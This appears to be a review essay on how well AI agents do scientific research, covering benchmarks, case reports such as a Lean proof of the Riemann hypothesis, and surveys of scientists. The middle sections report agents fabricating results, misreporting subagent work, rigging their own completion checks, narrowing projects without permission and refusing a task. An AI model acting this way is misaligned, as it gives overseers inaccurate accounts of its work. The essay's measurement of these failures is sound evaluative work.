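
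There were only two projects, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. The graders also had competing methods of their own, which could have biased them. That bias probably doesn't explain the rejections, because the AI reviewer had no competing method and made many of the same criticisms. The AI reviewer was milder, though, and mostly returned "weak reject". Because both papers were poor, the results don't show whether it can recognise a good paper or simply rejects everything.

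Other choices could have lowered the grades. The agents had to produce a paper and could not report that they had no answer, which may have encouraged the negative results. Anthropic had deliberately limited its strongest model, Fable 5, on this kind of AI research, so the team couldn't test it properly. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. They plan a larger round with GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Fable 5.

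### Open problems from national laboratories

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test that used agents from later in 2026 and graded their work against a list of conditions instead of relying on the grader's overall opinion. Ten scientists, most with ties to US national laboratories, proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to their own papers in fields such as quantum computing and plasma physics, and set out what a successful follow-up would have to show. Nine agents attempted all 15 with no time limit. If an agent stopped before it judged its own work complete, software relaunched it, up to five times.

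A valid submission had to meet every condition on integrity, completeness and scientific success. None of the 135 submissions did, and 114 failed on integrity, which covers fabrication and claims that nobody can trace to a record.

| Agent | Integrity conditions met | Scientists' other conditions met | Papers with full marks for integrity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 84% | 11 of 15 |
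| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90% | 80% | 4 of 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89% | 75% | 6 of 15 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 67% | 71% | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 60% | 67% | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65% | 60% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65% | 52% | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 57% | 53% | 0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 54% | 44% | 0 |

The strict rule exaggerates the failure. Of the submissions, 128 lacked required files or records, such as a plan dated before the experiments, which an editor might have asked for. Only 83 missed the scientific targets. If meeting 90% of the conditions had been enough, four of GPT-6 Astra's papers would have passed on scientific success. However, GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, so someone else needs to confirm its lead.

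Lee and colleagues found that Opus 4.8 made false claims of completed work in nine of its 15 papers, whereas Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating by the same model. Kirgis and colleagues looked for deliberate deception, and they had told the main agent to check its subagents, which misreported results five times. Lee and colleagues counted every claim that the records contradicted, whatever the reason. By their count, the problem is shrinking quickly, with false claims of completed work in two of Opus 5.5's papers and one of GPT-6 Astra's.

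The team also read the logs of 64 submissions. In 58 of them, the agent had checked its own work too leniently. Fable 5, for example, left four planned experiments out of its schedule and then built its completion check from that schedule, so the check reported 41 of 41 runs finished. In 34 logs, the agent recognised a shortfall and wrote it up as a limitation without trying to fix it. In 21, it narrowed the project without permission by running fewer experiments or choosing an easier comparison. A given agent did no better on the papers where it worked longer.

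### Rigour and novelty

Li and colleagues had AI judges examine the best solution that each of their seven models found for each task. The judges found a new method in only three of these 252 solutions (1.2%). Li and colleagues conclude that the agents of mid-2026 worked more like "engineering optimizers" than autonomous researchers. But each task had a fixed score and a limit of 2 to 12 hours, and under those conditions a sensible engineer would also combine known techniques.

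Agents had more freedom in a study that Rehaan Ahmad, Samuel Schmidgall and colleagues released in November 2026. According to Maier's *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (2026), 936 agents from 35 laboratories worked for 12 weeks, sharing a preprint server and chat rooms and reviewing one another's papers. People chose the topics and paid for the computing, but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) reports that the agents' research was more rigorous than people's but produced far fewer new concepts.

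The evidence that AI agents do rigorous research is limited. Two Gemini models compared 202 of the agents' papers with matched human preprints, without seeing the authors' names. On a ten-point scale, they rated the agents' papers about two points higher on experimental rigour and on keeping claims in line with evidence, and 0.39 points lower on novelty. The agents' overall lead came entirely from one laboratory, which had a structured procedure for replicating studies. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human ones.

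In the same study, only 22.6% of the agents' papers reported support for their main hypothesis, so the agents evidently did not hide negative results. But 68% of 552 abstracts with null results wrongly treated a non-significant finding as proof of no effect. Agents that acted as referees were useful when they ran code. When scripts tested 156 of their major criticisms on the original data, 77 of the criticisms overturned a paper's main conclusion. Referees that read only the text caught the flaw in 11 of 16 drafts, but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions.

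The gap in novelty looks much wider in a comparison of papers on continual learning, which is about teaching a model new things without erasing old ones. Among 166 human papers, 90% introduced something new, such as a method or a benchmark, compared with 20% of 125 agent studies. But major conferences, which select for novelty, had accepted all of the human papers, while nobody had filtered the agents' work. The true gap is probably smaller than this one but larger than the one in the Gemini ratings, since AI judges are poor at rating novelty.

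### TasteVal: choosing experiments when the goal is fixed

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, found that the best model now outperforms human experts at experimental taste, an important part of research. They define it as the ability to design informative experiments and draw the right conclusions from them. Each of their eight tasks poses a problem in AI development, such as choosing data for training a language model, and sets a score to improve.

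The model or person under test plays the researcher and writes no code. A separate agent, Claude Opus 4.8, carries out each experiment and reports back, so differences in coding skill hardly matter. A run ends after 40 hours of computing on one GPU, or 120 hours in all. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts with experience in the relevant areas, gave each paid time to study the literature first, and used the best human attempt on each task as the standard. The measure is

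$$M = \frac{\text{GPU hours the expert needs to reach score } s}{\text{GPU hours the model needs to reach score } s}$$

where s is the final score of whichever run ended lower, and that run counts as having used its full 40 hours. If a model passes the expert's final score after 20 hours, M is 40/20 = 2. The runs and tasks enter a geometric mean, so being four times as fast on one task and four times as slow on another averages out to 1.

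Claude Opus 5.5 reached a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), which corresponds to achieving in about 17 hours what the best expert achieved in 40. Each run cost about $280, compared with $9,100 for a person. The comparison disadvantages the model in one way, because it sets the model's average run against the best human attempt. The model refused one of the eight tasks, but its multiplier was little different, at 2.25, when all the contestants were compared on the other seven. The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while the quality of their final results, regardless of the computing used, has doubled only about every 15 months.

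The models won despite some poor research practices. The strongest experts first measured how much results varied from run to run, then ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, and it seldom abandoned an idea midway.

Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model search the literature for earlier versions of 540 of the submissions. None contained an invented component. Neither did the human experts' submissions, of which 20% were tuned versions of known recipes, 72% combined known parts and 8% modified known parts. So the 1.2% that Li and colleagues found may reflect the use of short, scored tasks more than a difference between models and people.

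### Why the same models both lead and fail

Better models explain only part of the contrast between these results. Opus 4.8 scored 0.84 on TasteVal, statistically level with the best experts, but received grades of 2 and 1 out of 6 in the shadow evaluations. Opus 5.5 led TasteVal but produced no valid paper on the national laboratories' problems.

A likelier reason is that TasteVal supplies much of what those agents lacked. The problem and the standard of success are set in advance, and two monitoring programs enforce the rules. Scoring usually takes under ten minutes, so an agent with a weak idea soon sees a lower score. In a shadow evaluation, the agent learns that an idea is weak from a written review, and it can respond by adding a caveat. It also has to recognise interesting results without a score to guide it. Jaffe and Sherburn point out that TasteVal does not test the choice of problems.

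The two kinds of test also reward different things. An agent can beat an expert on TasteVal by combining existing methods faster, which is valuable to a company with a clear target. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had saved its researchers weeks on training a smaller model. The shadow graders wanted an answer to a research question, which a faster search for a better score would not have given them. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of AI development depends on open-ended questions like theirs.

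The scaffold can supply some of the missing judgement. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery*, Du and Chung (2026) gave agents without web access the main questions of three ICLR papers and counted how many of the papers' findings they rediscovered. In one environment, Station, six agents pursue their own ideas. A supervising agent makes each one commit to a direction for a minimum period, and the agents must periodically consider whether human researchers would find their work interesting. Station recovered 62.7% of the findings, compared with 15.4% for a Codex system and at most 20.6% for a version of The AI Scientist with the same amount of experiment time.

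This scaffold had a much larger effect than the two simple ones Ríos-García and colleagues tested, and it targets the habit of giving up too early. The models may have seen some of the papers in training, but the rival systems ran on models from the same set and recovered far less. The score does not penalise dull findings, though, and Du and Chung report that the agents spent considerable effort on directions that people would find unpromising. The agents did worst, at 41.9%, on the task that left them the most to decide.

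The most direct evidence on how much seeing a score helps the models comes from a variation on TasteVal. Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method and the validation data on four tasks and told the models only that a hidden score existed. Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5 from 0.14 to 0.06. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant, and the human experts used for comparison could see their scores. Both models built their own tests. Opus 5.0 often looked for public datasets that might resemble the hidden one, while Opus 4.5 mostly reused part of its training data, which often predicted the real score poorly.

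## Case reports of discoveries made with AI

People who design tests such as TasteVal decide beforehand what counts as success. Scientists also publish case reports of results they wanted for their own sake and reached with the help of AI. One sound case report can refute the claim that AI cannot do something. But it is weak evidence of how often AI succeeds, and people often disagree about how much credit the AI deserves.

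| Case | What the AI supplied | What people supplied | How anybody knows it is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug pairs against breast cancer cells (GPT-4, 2025) | The pairs and the control drugs | The request and the laboratory work | Effect on cells in a dish |
| Gene transfer between bacteria (Co-Scientist, 2025) | The explanation | The question and background papers | Match with a laboratory's unpublished result |
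| A drug for an eye disease (Robin, 2025) | The strategy, the drugs and the data analysis | The disease and the bench work | Effect on cells in a dish |
| Repeated DNA in viruses (Claude, September 2026) | The search and the spotting of the pattern | The enzyme family to search and the bench work | RNA in infected bacteria, though the purpose is unknown |
| Riemann hypothesis (Claude, November 2026) | Many decisive steps and the formal proof | The opening strategy | Several independent proof checkers |
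| Minimum spanning trees (GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026) | The main ideas | Checking, simplifying and explaining | The researchers' own verification |
| A case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture (Gemini 4, December 2026) | The work of a team of agents | Guidance from a mathematician | Computer check of the main theorems |

### Drug pairs from GPT-4

In an early case, reported in *Scientific hypothesis generation by large language models*, Abdel-Rehim, Zenil and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4, a model from 2023, for pairs of affordable drugs that would together harm a common line of breast cancer cells but spare a line of non-cancerous ones. GPT-4 proposed 12 pairs, none of which the researchers could find in the cancer literature. They tested all 12 without first screening out weak candidates.

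Their measure compares each pair with the better of its two drugs. If E is the harm done to the cancer cells, the score is

$$S = \operatorname{average}\big[E_{AB} - \max(E_A, E_B)\big]$$

over all the combinations of doses. A score above zero means that the second drug added something.

Three of GPT-4's 12 suggested pairs are usually said to have worked because they scored 4.83, 3.29 and 2.49, more than either of the two pairs of cancer drugs that served as positive controls. However, the controls scored only 1.02 and −2.59, and nine of the 12 pairs beat the weaker one, a combination that doctors commonly use. GPT-4 had picked the controls itself, and Abdel-Rehim and colleagues concede that it may have been wiser to choose them themselves.

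The researchers then gave GPT-4 a summary of the results and asked for more pairs. Three of its four new pairs scored above zero, at 1.81, 1.53 and 0.56. The researchers also repeated three of the original pairs, whose scores changed by +1.46, +0.48 and −1.39 between rounds. These changes were about as large as most of the new effects. The researchers did not repeat the pair that scored highest in the first round, and they did not compare GPT-4's pairs with pairs chosen at random or by a pharmacologist.

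GPT-4's reasons for choosing drug pairs were worse than the choices themselves. It paired cimetidine with another drug because cimetidine reduces stomach acid, and acarbose with another because acarbose deprives cells of glucose. Cimetidine acts in the stomach and acarbose slows digestion in the gut, so neither effect would occur in a dish of cells. Both pairs scored below zero. But furosemide, which GPT-4 chose for its effect on how the body reabsorbs sodium, belonged to a pair that scored 0.72. An expert reading these explanations would have been right to call the reasoning shallow, though that judgment applies to a model that is now three years old.

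### How Co-Scientist and Robin work

Later systems put a hypothesis through several rounds of criticism before a person sees it. Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026) describes a group of Gemini-based agents, with a supervisor agent that divides up the work. A scientist supplies a research goal. One agent proposes hypotheses from the literature, and another groups similar ones so that the search stays broad. A reviewing agent looks for errors and checks novelty, and a ranking agent compares hypotheses through simulated debates. An evolution agent combines and refines the winners, and the cycle repeats. Finally, the system writes a proposal for the scientist to review.

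The ranking uses Elo ratings, which come from chess. If hypotheses A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the standard form of the method is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}, \qquad R_A' = R_A + K\,(S_A - E_A)$$

where E_A is the chance that A should win, S_A is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets the size of the adjustment. With K = 32, a hypothesis that beats an equal gains 16 points, and one that beats a rival rated 400 points higher gains about 29.

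The rating is based on a Gemini model's judgments of which hypothesis is more convincing, and Bao and colleagues found that older AI judges agreed poorly with scientists on such judgments. Google DeepMind tries to compensate by using most of the computing for verification, in which agents check claims against published papers and databases of proteins and drug-like molecules. These checks can catch a hypothesis that contradicts the published record, but not one contradicted only by unpublished failed experiments.

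The first laboratory results came in 2025. Specialists chose which of Co-Scientist's suggested drugs for a form of leukaemia to test, and some of the drugs slowed the growth of leukaemia cells in a dish. At Stanford, Gary Peltz's team tested drugs against three targets that Co-Scientist had proposed for liver scarring. Drugs against two of the targets reduced scarring in small pieces of liver tissue grown in the laboratory. The biologist Steven O'Reilly objected in *New Scientist* that drugs of this kind were already well known to reduce scarring.

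Robin, built by the nonprofit laboratory FutureHouse, also analyses the results and proposes the next experiment. FutureHouse's scientists entered the name of a disease, dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin's literature agents read several hundred papers, and an AI judge ranked possible strategies by comparing them in pairs. The top-ranked strategy was to help the cells behind the retina clear away debris. Robin then suggested a suitable laboratory test and a list of drugs.

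People ran the test, and Robin's analysis agent processed the data. One drug that did well blocks an enzyme called ROCK. Robin then suggested measuring gene activity in the treated cells, and the results pointed to a protein that pumps fats out of the cells. It also proposed a second set of drugs, of which the best was ripasudil, another ROCK blocker that doctors in Japan already prescribe for glaucoma. The evidence came from cells in a dish, so it could not show whether ripasudil helps patients.

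*Nature* published papers on both systems in May 2026. In both cases, people chose the question, turned the proposed experiment into a procedure their own laboratory could follow, and did the bench work. An outline such as "measure how well these cells clear debris" leaves open most of the decisions described in the trehalose example. These cases are good evidence that the systems can suggest ideas worth testing, but they show little about whether an assistant can write a complete protocol.

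### The hypothesis about gene transfer

In Co-Scientist's best-known case, no experiment followed the hypothesis because researchers had already done it. José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London study stretches of DNA that move from one bacterium to another. These stretches make their own protein shell but take their tail from a virus. A given tail usually fits only a few hosts, so it was unclear how the same stretch could turn up in several species of bacteria. The team had found, but not yet published, that the DNA picks up tails from many different viruses and that the tail determines which bacteria it can enter.

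Penadés gave Co-Scientist the question with some background. Two days later it returned several hypotheses and ranked the team's own answer first. Google presented this as matching a discovery that had taken the team years.

*New Scientist* then pointed out that the background included a 2023 paper from Penadés's team, which had already reported that these stretches of DNA take tails from viruses. The paper lacked the last step, because the team still thought that the DNA could only take a tail from a virus infecting the same cell. The team later found that the DNA can also use tails left floating outside. Penadés told the magazine that all the pieces had already been published separately and that the system had put them together.

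Both descriptions can be true. Co-Scientist could not have copied the conclusion, but a reader of the 2023 paper was one step away from it. *New Scientist* suggested that Co-Scientist may have reached it by ignoring the limitation that had held the team back. If so, the success was partly luck, since a system that ignores stated limitations will also propose many impossible things. Comparing a decade of work with two days is also unfair, because most of the decade went into finding the facts that Co-Scientist received at the start and into the experiments that established the answer.

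### An accuracy audit of Kosmos

Kosmos, from FutureHouse's commercial offshoot Edison Scientific, takes a dataset and a goal from a user and works for up to 12 hours, analysing the data and reading papers in parallel. In an average run it reads about 1,500 papers and writes about 42,000 lines of code. Unusually, its developers measured how often it was wrong. In an audit published in November 2025, outside scientists checked 102 statements from three of its reports.

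| Type of statement | Judged accurate | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Based on data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Based on the literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Synthesis and interpretation | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% |

More than four in ten interpretive statements were wrong. The overall figure obscures this result, which is the most useful one because people read a research report mainly for its interpretation. There were only 19 interpretive statements, so their true accuracy could plausibly lie anywhere between 36% and 77%. Errors also build up. If a conclusion needs three correct statements about the data and one correct interpretation, and the errors are independent, it will hold in about 36% of cases (0.855³ × 0.579).

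The pattern matches the results of literature review tests, in which models of the same period copied facts better than they judged them. Edison Scientific also described seven discoveries by Kosmos, three of which reproduced findings that the system had not seen during the run. Those seven cases alone would give a reader a much higher opinion of Kosmos than the audit supports.

### The dispute over Claude's viral DNA

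The most contested case in biology began on 23 September 2026, when Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that its model had made a discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Claude had searched among reverse transcriptases, enzymes that write DNA from an RNA template. According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), about 950 copies of Claude worked for 21 hours, which is up to 20,000 agent-hours, or ten years of work for one person. They gathered more than 200,000 of the enzymes, picked out 3,500 candidate systems and wrote reports on 20.

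One of the 20 was a family of enzymes in viruses that infect bacteria. The enzyme's gene sits next to a partner gene and a long row of evenly spaced repeats, each about 200 DNA letters long. This layout resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence system in which a row of repeats stores the sequences that direct an enzyme to its target. The resemblance attracted so much attention because biologists have turned CRISPR into a tool for editing genes.

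Anthropic cites its records as evidence that Claude made the discovery. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, report that in the session transcripts, Claude read the raw DNA and recognised the odd repeats by itself. They also found signals inside the model, Mythos 5, that respond to repeated DNA. A standard search program sorts sequences by features somebody chose in advance, so it would have missed a pattern nobody had thought to look for. Yoon and colleagues argue that noticing such anomalies has until now needed a human expert.

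Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who used Claude extensively while finishing his doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, disagrees. He told CNN that his unpublished work describes the same viral patterns and is "essentially the same finding". He had kept his dissertation drafts and analyses on a private Claude account. *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in the Irish Times, also reports that his team had been sharing its research with Claude. Mestre does not accuse Anthropic of taking his work on purpose, and he says he cannot demonstrate it. He thinks it more plausible that the search drew on far more earlier knowledge and human direction than "autonomous discovery" suggests. Anthropic did not respond to CNN's request for comment.

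If Mestre's dated drafts describe the same repeats and partner gene, he saw them first, regardless of what Claude did. That would not mean Claude learned of them from him, since the sequences are in public databases. Establishing a link would require evidence that his files had entered the model's training data or the agents' working material. The transcripts are decent evidence that the agents examined the DNA directly, but a model that already had some idea of what to expect could produce a similar transcript. Neither side can prove its case until outsiders can see both Mestre's drafts and Anthropic's training records.

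Anthropic's scientists chose the enzyme family, wrote the prompt, built the software around the model and did the laboratory work. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin noted that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists, and said such systems are "really good at grunt work when orchestrated by experts in the field". But the agents chose for themselves which of thousands of systems looked odd, which requires more judgement than "grunt work" implies. Readers can't tell how good that judgement was without knowing how the other 19 candidates turned out.

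The finding is modest so far. When a virus infected Staphylococcus bacteria, the repeats produced distinct short RNA molecules, so they probably have some function. That function is unknown, and nobody has shown that the system edits genes. Bassi (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System*, nevertheless calls the work a major advance because the AI did most of it alone. Feng Zhang, one of the pioneers of CRISPR, called it "genuinely intriguing". Gustavo Sudre of King's College London said that most of the work lies in turning an interesting pattern into useful knowledge.

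### The Riemann hypothesis

In mathematics nobody has to wait for an experiment, and the cases are far stronger. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns how regularly the prime numbers occur. The number of primes up to x, written π(x), stays close to a smooth function called li(x). The hypothesis is equivalent to a tight limit on the gap between them:

$$|\pi(x) - \mathrm{li}(x)| < \frac{\sqrt{x}\,\ln x}{8\pi} \quad \text{for } x \ge 2657$$

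For the primes up to a million, this guarantees that the estimate is off by less than 550. Mathematicians usually state the hypothesis in terms of the zeta function, which encodes the primes. Under the hypothesis, all the function's zeros, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single vertical line.

In August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) described a failed attempt on the Riemann hypothesis. During the attempt, an unreleased version of Claude raised the proven lower bound on the share of zeros that lie on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2%. By October an AI had proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement that every zero lies at least a fixed distance from the edge of the region where zeros can occur. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full hypothesis that he had found with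 Claude.

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) shows that in the week before the announcement, a prediction site still forecast a proof around 2035. It also quotes at length from Alpöge's letter, which is the best account of who did what.

Alpöge supplied the opening strategy. He wanted to combine two ideas that already worked together in a simplified setting, and he guided Claude to the corresponding setting for the real problem. After that, he writes, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". His main example concerns a method that the mathematician Sergei Stepanov used on a related problem, in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. In its simplest form, the method counts points by constructing a polynomial that vanishes at all of them. If a non-zero polynomial of degree D vanishes m times over at each of N points, then

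$$N m \le D, \qquad \text{so} \qquad N \le \frac{D}{m}$$

and a high multiplicity m gives a strong bound. To test for multiplicity one differentiates, and whole numbers have no obvious derivative. The new proof gets a similar effect from theta lifts, operations that carry a function with one kind of symmetry to a function with another, by applying them one after another in a chain. For a sum over the primes up to X, Claude suggested a chain of length √X. Alpöge expected this detail to make fellow mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

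This testimony comes from an employee of the company that makes Claude, and nobody else saw the work as it happened. But the testimony matters only for assigning credit, because the theorem's truth does not depend on it.

#### How mathematicians checked the proof

The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A small program called the kernel accepts a Lean proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. The code could still prove something slightly different from the Riemann Hypothesis, or exploit a fault in the software. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four things that its volunteers checked within a day.

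- The statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, the shared library of Lean mathematics, is correct. Experts in number theory had already vetted it.
- Alpöge's code compiles without errors. Dozens of people ran it and obtained the same exported proof.
- The theorem it proves is exactly Mathlib's statement. Two independent tools compared them.
- The proof is valid. Lean's own kernel accepted it, and so did several checkers that other people had written in different programming languages.

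In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026), a mathematician at MIT, found that all 175,187 modules compiled and that the main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms. One of the independent checkers needed less than half an hour for the whole proof. Two of the checkers come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false result, provided that ordinary set theory is sound. The checks also ran on an inert copy of the proof, so hidden malicious code could not have interfered. Sutherland ran them with Claude Code, an AI programming agent, but they do not depend on trusting it, since anyone can repeat them.

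### Other proofs from late 2026

The Riemann hypothesis was not an isolated success. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of a 1979 conjecture by Leslie Valiant within hours of each other in late November. The conjecture concerns the permanent of a square table of numbers. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the permanent is ad + bc, while the determinant is ad − bc. Computers can calculate the determinant of a large table quickly. Both proofs show that no comparably quick method exists for the permanent, despite the small difference in the formula, and Lean has verified both. Because two rival companies' AI systems found proofs separately, the result is hard to attribute to one gifted user.

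The human contribution is clearer in a result from computer science. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that joins every point in a network. A method from 1995 finds it in time proportional to the number of possible links, but it makes random choices. Another, from 2000, avoids randomness but is slower by a factor that stays below five for any network that could exist. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song closed this gap in November 2026. As the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, they credit the main ideas entirely to GPT-6.2 Astra and say they verified, simplified and clarified the argument.

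In December, Google DeepMind announced a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of predictions from the 1980s about class groups. Class groups measure how far a number system departs from the rule that every number splits into primes in only one way. *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports that the mathematician Carlo Pagano guided a team of AI agents and that a computer checked the main theorems.

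People and AI divided the work differently in the three cases. Alpöge's contribution mattered most at the start, Pagano guided the agents, and Khanna and colleagues did most of their work after the idea existed. All were experts, so the cases cannot show what a less expert user would have achieved. Finding that out would take a controlled test of the human contribution.

### What a checked proof implies about reasoning

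Lean rejects any unsupported step, so a proof it accepts cannot rest on unsound steps. Claude also did no worse than specialists, who had failed at the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years. The general claim that AI reasoning is shallow is false.

A defender of the claim could answer that the system may have guessed badly thousands of times while a checker rejected the bad guesses. If a proof needs 100 decisions with ten options each, only one of which works, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible chains of decisions. Searching them could take that many attempts if only the finished proof is checked, but 1,000 are enough if every decision is checked. Easy checks at each step therefore allow a system with fairly ordinary judgement to complete long chains of reasoning.

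A checker can confirm a step only after somebody has stated it. Most of the difficulty is in choosing intermediate statements that are both true and useful, and Lean doesn't help with that. According to Alpöge, Claude made some of those choices in the Riemann proof, including the length of the chain. Checking explains how the system could succeed despite being wrong often, but not where the good ideas came from.

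The successes in mathematics and the failures in reasoning traces need not conflict. Opus 5.5 ranked first in tests where it chose experiments and could see a score, but it accepted untested explanations in TwinLab-Bench, which had no check to reject them.

Some people doubt that the proof is an achievement. Nobody has read it through, and Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a written version passed 250,000 pages, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop". McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further and argue that the AI's output is not a proof, because a proof has to be something people can share and understand.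 Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, takes the opposite view, that AI has overtaken people in perhaps the hardest mental task.

De Toffoli and Duede are right that understanding was much of what mathematicians wanted. But they also observe that human proofs are often incomplete and full of unstated assumptions, so their definition has the awkward result that a human proof with gaps can count as a proof while a complete one that nobody can follow does not. It seems simpler to say that the theorem is proved but still needs to be explained. The mathematician Terence Tao, whom McBurnett also quotes, wants the profession to put less weight on being first and more on what he calls "proof digestion".

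Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have unpacked the October proof, and that one of them called its implications "staggering". Khanna and colleagues did the same for their algorithm before they released it. In mathematics, then, human refinement now more often means making a correct result understandable than fixing errors.

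### Failures and credit

A collection of successes doesn't show how many attempts were made, so ten reported discoveries could come from 12 attempts or 12,000. A company that sells the model has even less reason than other researchers to report failed attempts.

The few reports that include failures are therefore especially valuable. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes how Javier Gómez-Serrano and his colleagues tried AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that improves solutions through repeated small changes, on 67 mathematical problems. It slightly improved on the best known solution in 23 cases, matched it in 36 and fell short in eight. Reporting only the 23 improvements would have given a very different impression. Gómez-Serrano adds that an expert could probably have obtained any one of the improvements in a few months, so the gain was in covering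 so many areas at once.

Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports a similar range in biology. Claude designed small proteins to bind tightly to a target protein, as many medicines do. The share of designs that worked ranged from 90% for the easiest target to 0% for the hardest. A case report on either target alone would have been accurate but would not have helped predict the results for another.

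Researchers almost never publish complete failures. An exception is *200 AI attempts at the Riemann Hypothesis. Zero proofs. Surprisingly interesting* (2026), which describes an agent that ran more than 200 research cycles over six months, under a rule that forbade it to claim progress, and proved nothing. The report came out in May 2026, half a year before Alpöge's proof, so the agent's failure did not show a lasting limit of AI.

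Announcements can mislead even when they are true. Quanta Magazine reported that over the Thanksgiving weekend of 2026, rumours spread that Anthropic had found a fast way to factor large numbers, which would break much of the world's encryption. The company then announced an attack on one little-used encryption method. The attack would need a quantum computer with more quantum bits than there are atoms in the known universe.

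Assigning credit for discoveries made with AI is as difficult as counting them. When OpenAI announced in September that its model had solved a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, mathematicians were already trading rumours about where the proof came from. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that the company denied all the allegations. A checker such as Lean can verify that a theorem is true, but it doesn't record who came up with each step.

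Better records would help with both problems. Developers could publish their list of research problems before they start, as researchers register the plan for a drug trial, and then report every outcome. They could also release the full, dated transcripts and every paper and file the system received. In the gene-transfer case, a journalist needed only a list of the background papers to work out how much the AI had added.

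## Surveys of scientists and records of use

Most research with AI is ordinary work that ends in neither a celebrated proof nor a published failure. Researchers study this work by surveying scientists about how they use AI assistants or by examining records of what people asked the assistants to do. These sources cover far more people than case reports do.

### Where scientists save time

Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, used a survey of 637 scientists in the UK and the US, about 15 million anonymous interactions with Google's Gemini models, and an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised AI models such as the protein-structure predictor AlphaFold. To find the scientific Gemini interactions, they discarded private and educational requests, kept the occupations in which research is common, and had a program pick out the scientific work.

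The scientists said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and they put most of that time back into research. Nearly half used some form of AI every day. Language models helped mainly with general analysis, coding and manuscripts, while specialised models made predictions, generated data and classified things. The seven hours cover AI of every kind, so some of the saving probably came from tools other than research assistants.

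Physical experiments and data collection gained least. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall quotes the biomedical data scientist James Zou as saying that automated laboratories still handle a narrow range of work, mostly in chemistry, and that animal experiments are much harder to automate.

| What the surveyed scientists reported | Share |
|---|---|
| Their main bottleneck moved downstream in the past two years | 44% |
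| Their backlog of untested hypotheses grew | 41% |
| Their backlog shrank | about 25% |
| Among those who save time: checking AI output takes more than a tenth of the time saved | 89% |
| Among those who save time: checking takes more than a quarter of it | 46% |

### The moving bottleneck

Codreanu and colleagues use "moving bottleneck" to mean that once AI speeds up the early stages of a study, the later stages hold it back. For example, a laboratory that can test six hypotheses a month but thinks of only five testable ones is limited by its ideas. If AI raises the number of hypotheses to ten, the laboratory still tests six, and the queue grows by four a month.

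The same logic limits how much faster a whole project can go. If AI makes a share p of the work s times as fast, the project as a whole speeds up by

$$S = \frac{1}{(1 - p) + p/s}$$

which computer scientists know as Amdahl's law. Take a project with 40 days of reading, coding and writing and 60 days of growing and measuring cells. If AI doubles the speed of the first part, the project takes 80 days and S is 1.25. If AI reduces the first part to nothing, the project still takes 60 days, and S cannot exceed 1.67.

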